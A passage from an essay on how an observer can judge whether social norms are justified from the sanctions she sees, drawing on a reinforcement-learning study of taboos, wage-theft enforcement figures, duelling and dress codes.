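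Groups with either set of taboos ended up better off than groups with none. For a time, the groups with the pointless taboo did best. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and these groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing and complying. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Once agents punished reliably, each one could more easily learn which berries to avoid. To check this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Those trained with both taboos were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

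*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) describes another benefit. Pointless rules that impose little burden give members of a group more chances to see whether others enforce the group's rules. In simulations, groups with many such rules were less likely to collapse when their members suddenly and wrongly came to doubt that others would punish violations.

This might justify the taboo for a while, since each agent gives up one plentiful kind of berry and all of them are poisoned less often. But the gain in the group's total reward did not last. An earlier draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), calls the costs "a strong counterweight" to such rules' usefulness in the real world. The agents also had no way to tell one another which berry was poisonous. Where people can explain the danger, it is hard to justify punishing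 someone for eating harmless fruit so that others can practise.

The simulation is also a limited guide to human dress codes. The researchers chose the taboos and supplied the reward for punishing, and they say that the higher earnings do not show why pointless rules evolved in human societies. Every agent gave up the same berry, whereas a ban on headscarves does not affect most people but forces others to choose between a job and a religious duty. A mild dress code with easy exemptions could pass the contractualist test, but a strict one would probably fail. In reflective equilibrium, a background theory about the benefits of practice could support a dress code if there were evidence that people benefit as the agents did.

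An observer could not have learned from the punishments alone which taboo was useful. Agents earned 15 points for punishing either offence, so they had the same incentive to enforce both.

### Wage theft

Employers commit wage theft when they pay workers less than the law requires. Few people defend the practice, but employers are rarely punished for it. In May 2025 the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division had 611 investigators for 11 million workplaces, or one for every 18,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wage Division Investigative Ranks Hit 52-Year Low Under Trump* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware had none.

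Rutgers University's *Labor investigator staffing hits 52-year low, raising the risk of wage theft* puts wage theft at $13 billion. The division recovered $259 million for nearly 177,000 workers in the 2025 fiscal year, according to LCPtracker (2026), a software vendor. That is about 2 per cent of the Rutgers figure, though the two may not cover exactly the same violations.

A learner that treated every unpunished act as approved would conclude that wage theft is acceptable. Suppose that an inspector who examines a payroll will penalise underpayment with probability 0.8 if the rule against it is justified and 0.2 if it is not. If inspectors examine every payroll, an unpunished case is 4 to 1 evidence against the rule being justified. If they examine one in a hundred, the probability of no penalty is 0.992 if the rule is justified and 0.998 if it is not, so a single unpunished case is almost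 no evidence against it. An observer can learn more from what inspectors do when they find underpayment.

The shortage of inspectors could itself be evidence that legislators did not think wage theft serious, since they might otherwise have hired more. But given their interests, legislators might well hire too few inspectors even if they thought wage theft was wrong. Recovered wages go to the workers, so inspectors do not bring in money for the government as parking fines did for Ferguson. Employers usually have more political influence than the people they underpay, and a worker who complains may lose her job or, if she is an immigrant, fear deportation.

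The other two methods support the rule without relying on sanctions as evidence. The division recovered an average of $1,465 per worker. Anyone who thinks a cashier may not take that much from the till can hardly think her employer may keep the same amount out of her wages. On the contractualist test, the worker loses money she has earned and may need for rent, while the employer loses only money he owed. An owner whose shop would close if he paid the legal minimum has a stronger objection, but it applies to the level of the minimum wage and does not excuse him from paying wages he has promised.

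| Rule | Sanctions, allowing for motives | Reflective equilibrium | Contractualist test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentlemen must accept duels | Strong support if profit is the only motive considered, almost none if reputation is included | Most people today would reject it | Fails where there is other redress |
| Speed limits | Tickets give little support | Supports reasonable limits | Reasonable limits pass, but some fines fail |
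| Dress codes | Little support | Depends on indirect benefits | Mild codes with exemptions may pass |
| Employers must pay what they owe | Missing penalties show little | Strong support | Passes |

### Combining the methods

An onlooker could use a justification test to set her prior, and then update it on the sanctions she sees. This would have helped with duelling, where the sanctions, properly understood, left her close to her prior. But the tests give verdicts rather than the probability she needs. If she thinks her use of the contractualist test gives the right answer nine times in ten, she might start at 0.9 for a rule that passes, but she has no record of past successes to base that figure on.

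She may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a Southern gentleman's moral judgments make him 90 per cent sure (odds of 9 to 1) that the duelling code is justified. He then sees his neighbours shun a man who refused a duel, thinks this is four times as likely if the code is justified as if it isn't, and becomes 97 per cent sure. But if he formed his moral judgments by watching the same neighbours shun other refusers, he has already counted their opinion and should stay near 90 per cent at most. Someone who grew up where nobody punished wage theft might make the same mistake in the other direction, first absorbing the idea that it was normal and then citing the lack of punishment as further proof.

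Consulting people who grew up under different sanctions helps only partly, since Northerners who despised duelling had grown up with newspapers that ridiculed it. But if people's judgments follow whatever their own society punishes, that suggests the judgments and the sanctions are not separate evidence.

Another option is to use the test as a veto, so that a rule that fails it, such as the duelling code, never counts as justified, however many people enforce it. But people often do not know what a rule is for. Köster and colleagues mention that eating maize without first soaking it in an alkaline solution damages health over the long term, and that many cultures soak it without knowing why. A villager who applied the contractualist test would see the work of soaking and no benefit, and would veto a rule that was protecting her. Likewise, an agent that ignored every taboo without a visible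 purpose would eat the poisonous berries. A veto is safer if the onlooker reserves it for rules that impose severe and well-understood burdens. It also cannot support a good rule that nobody enforces, because it can only remove rules.

The onlooker could instead save the test for cases where the evidence is weak or the stakes are high, much as Levine and colleagues propose for AI systems. Their approach could let a doctor in an ordinary car pass a sign reading "emergency vehicles only". The extra reasoning is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the effort.

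Under that condition, an overconfident onlooker will skip tests she needs, because she expects to learn almost nothing from them. Suppose that following an unjustified rule does 100 units of harm, and that a careful test takes effort equivalent to 5 units and would catch three-quarters of such mistakes without causing new ones. If she is 80 per cent sure that the rule is justified, she expects the test to save 15 units (0.2 × 0.75 × 100), so she should use it. If she is 99 per cent sure, she expects to save only 0.75 units, so she will skip it. An onlooker who had treated ten shunnings as million-to-one evidence for the duelling code would therefore never test it. To avoid this, she can test any rule that could ruin or kill people, however well supported it seems. She would still miss rules that do a little harm to the same people every day, as a dress code can.

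### Believing, complying and enforcing

Hamilton had moral and religious objections to duelling, and both New York and New Jersey had outlawed it. He fought because he thought his usefulness in future public crises would depend on "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular". He thus complied with a rule he did not believe was justified, though he wrote beforehand that he intended to waste his first shot.

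How confident someone needs to be before complying with a norm depends on what is at stake. Suppose wearing a tie causes a newcomer 1 unit of discomfort, and going without one would do 10 units of harm if the dress code mattered. She should wear the tie even if she is only 11 per cent sure that the code matters. She would need to be far more confident before accepting a duel because honour requires it, since she might kill someone.

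Other people may also take compliance as a sign that the rule has support. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on examples of accepted behaviour, such as children's stories from ten or twenty years ago, may help perpetuate norms that people are abandoning.

Punishing someone else usually calls for more confidence than complying, because the target suffers if the enforcer is mistaken. The enforcer can also be wrong in more ways. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that a rule is justified, 90 per cent sure that the target broke it, and 90 per cent sure that the penalty is proportionate. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 73 per cent. If a deserved penalty does 1 unit of good and an undeserved one does 4 units of harm, she should be at least 80 per cent sure before imposing it. She could therefore reasonably believe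 that the rule is justified and follow it herself without punishing the target.

Groups also have rules about who should punish and how, which researchers call metanorms. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that metanorms vary substantially between societies. A worker may be certain her employer is stealing wages and still think she should report him to an inspector instead of taking the money back herself.

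Sanctions are especially misleading evidence when people enforce a rule they doubt. In experiments by Willer and colleagues, observers took people who enforced a norm to be sincere supporters of it. A gentleman who shunned refusers only to protect his reputation would have given everyone who saw him, including gentlemen who privately shared his doubts, another reason to think the code had real support.
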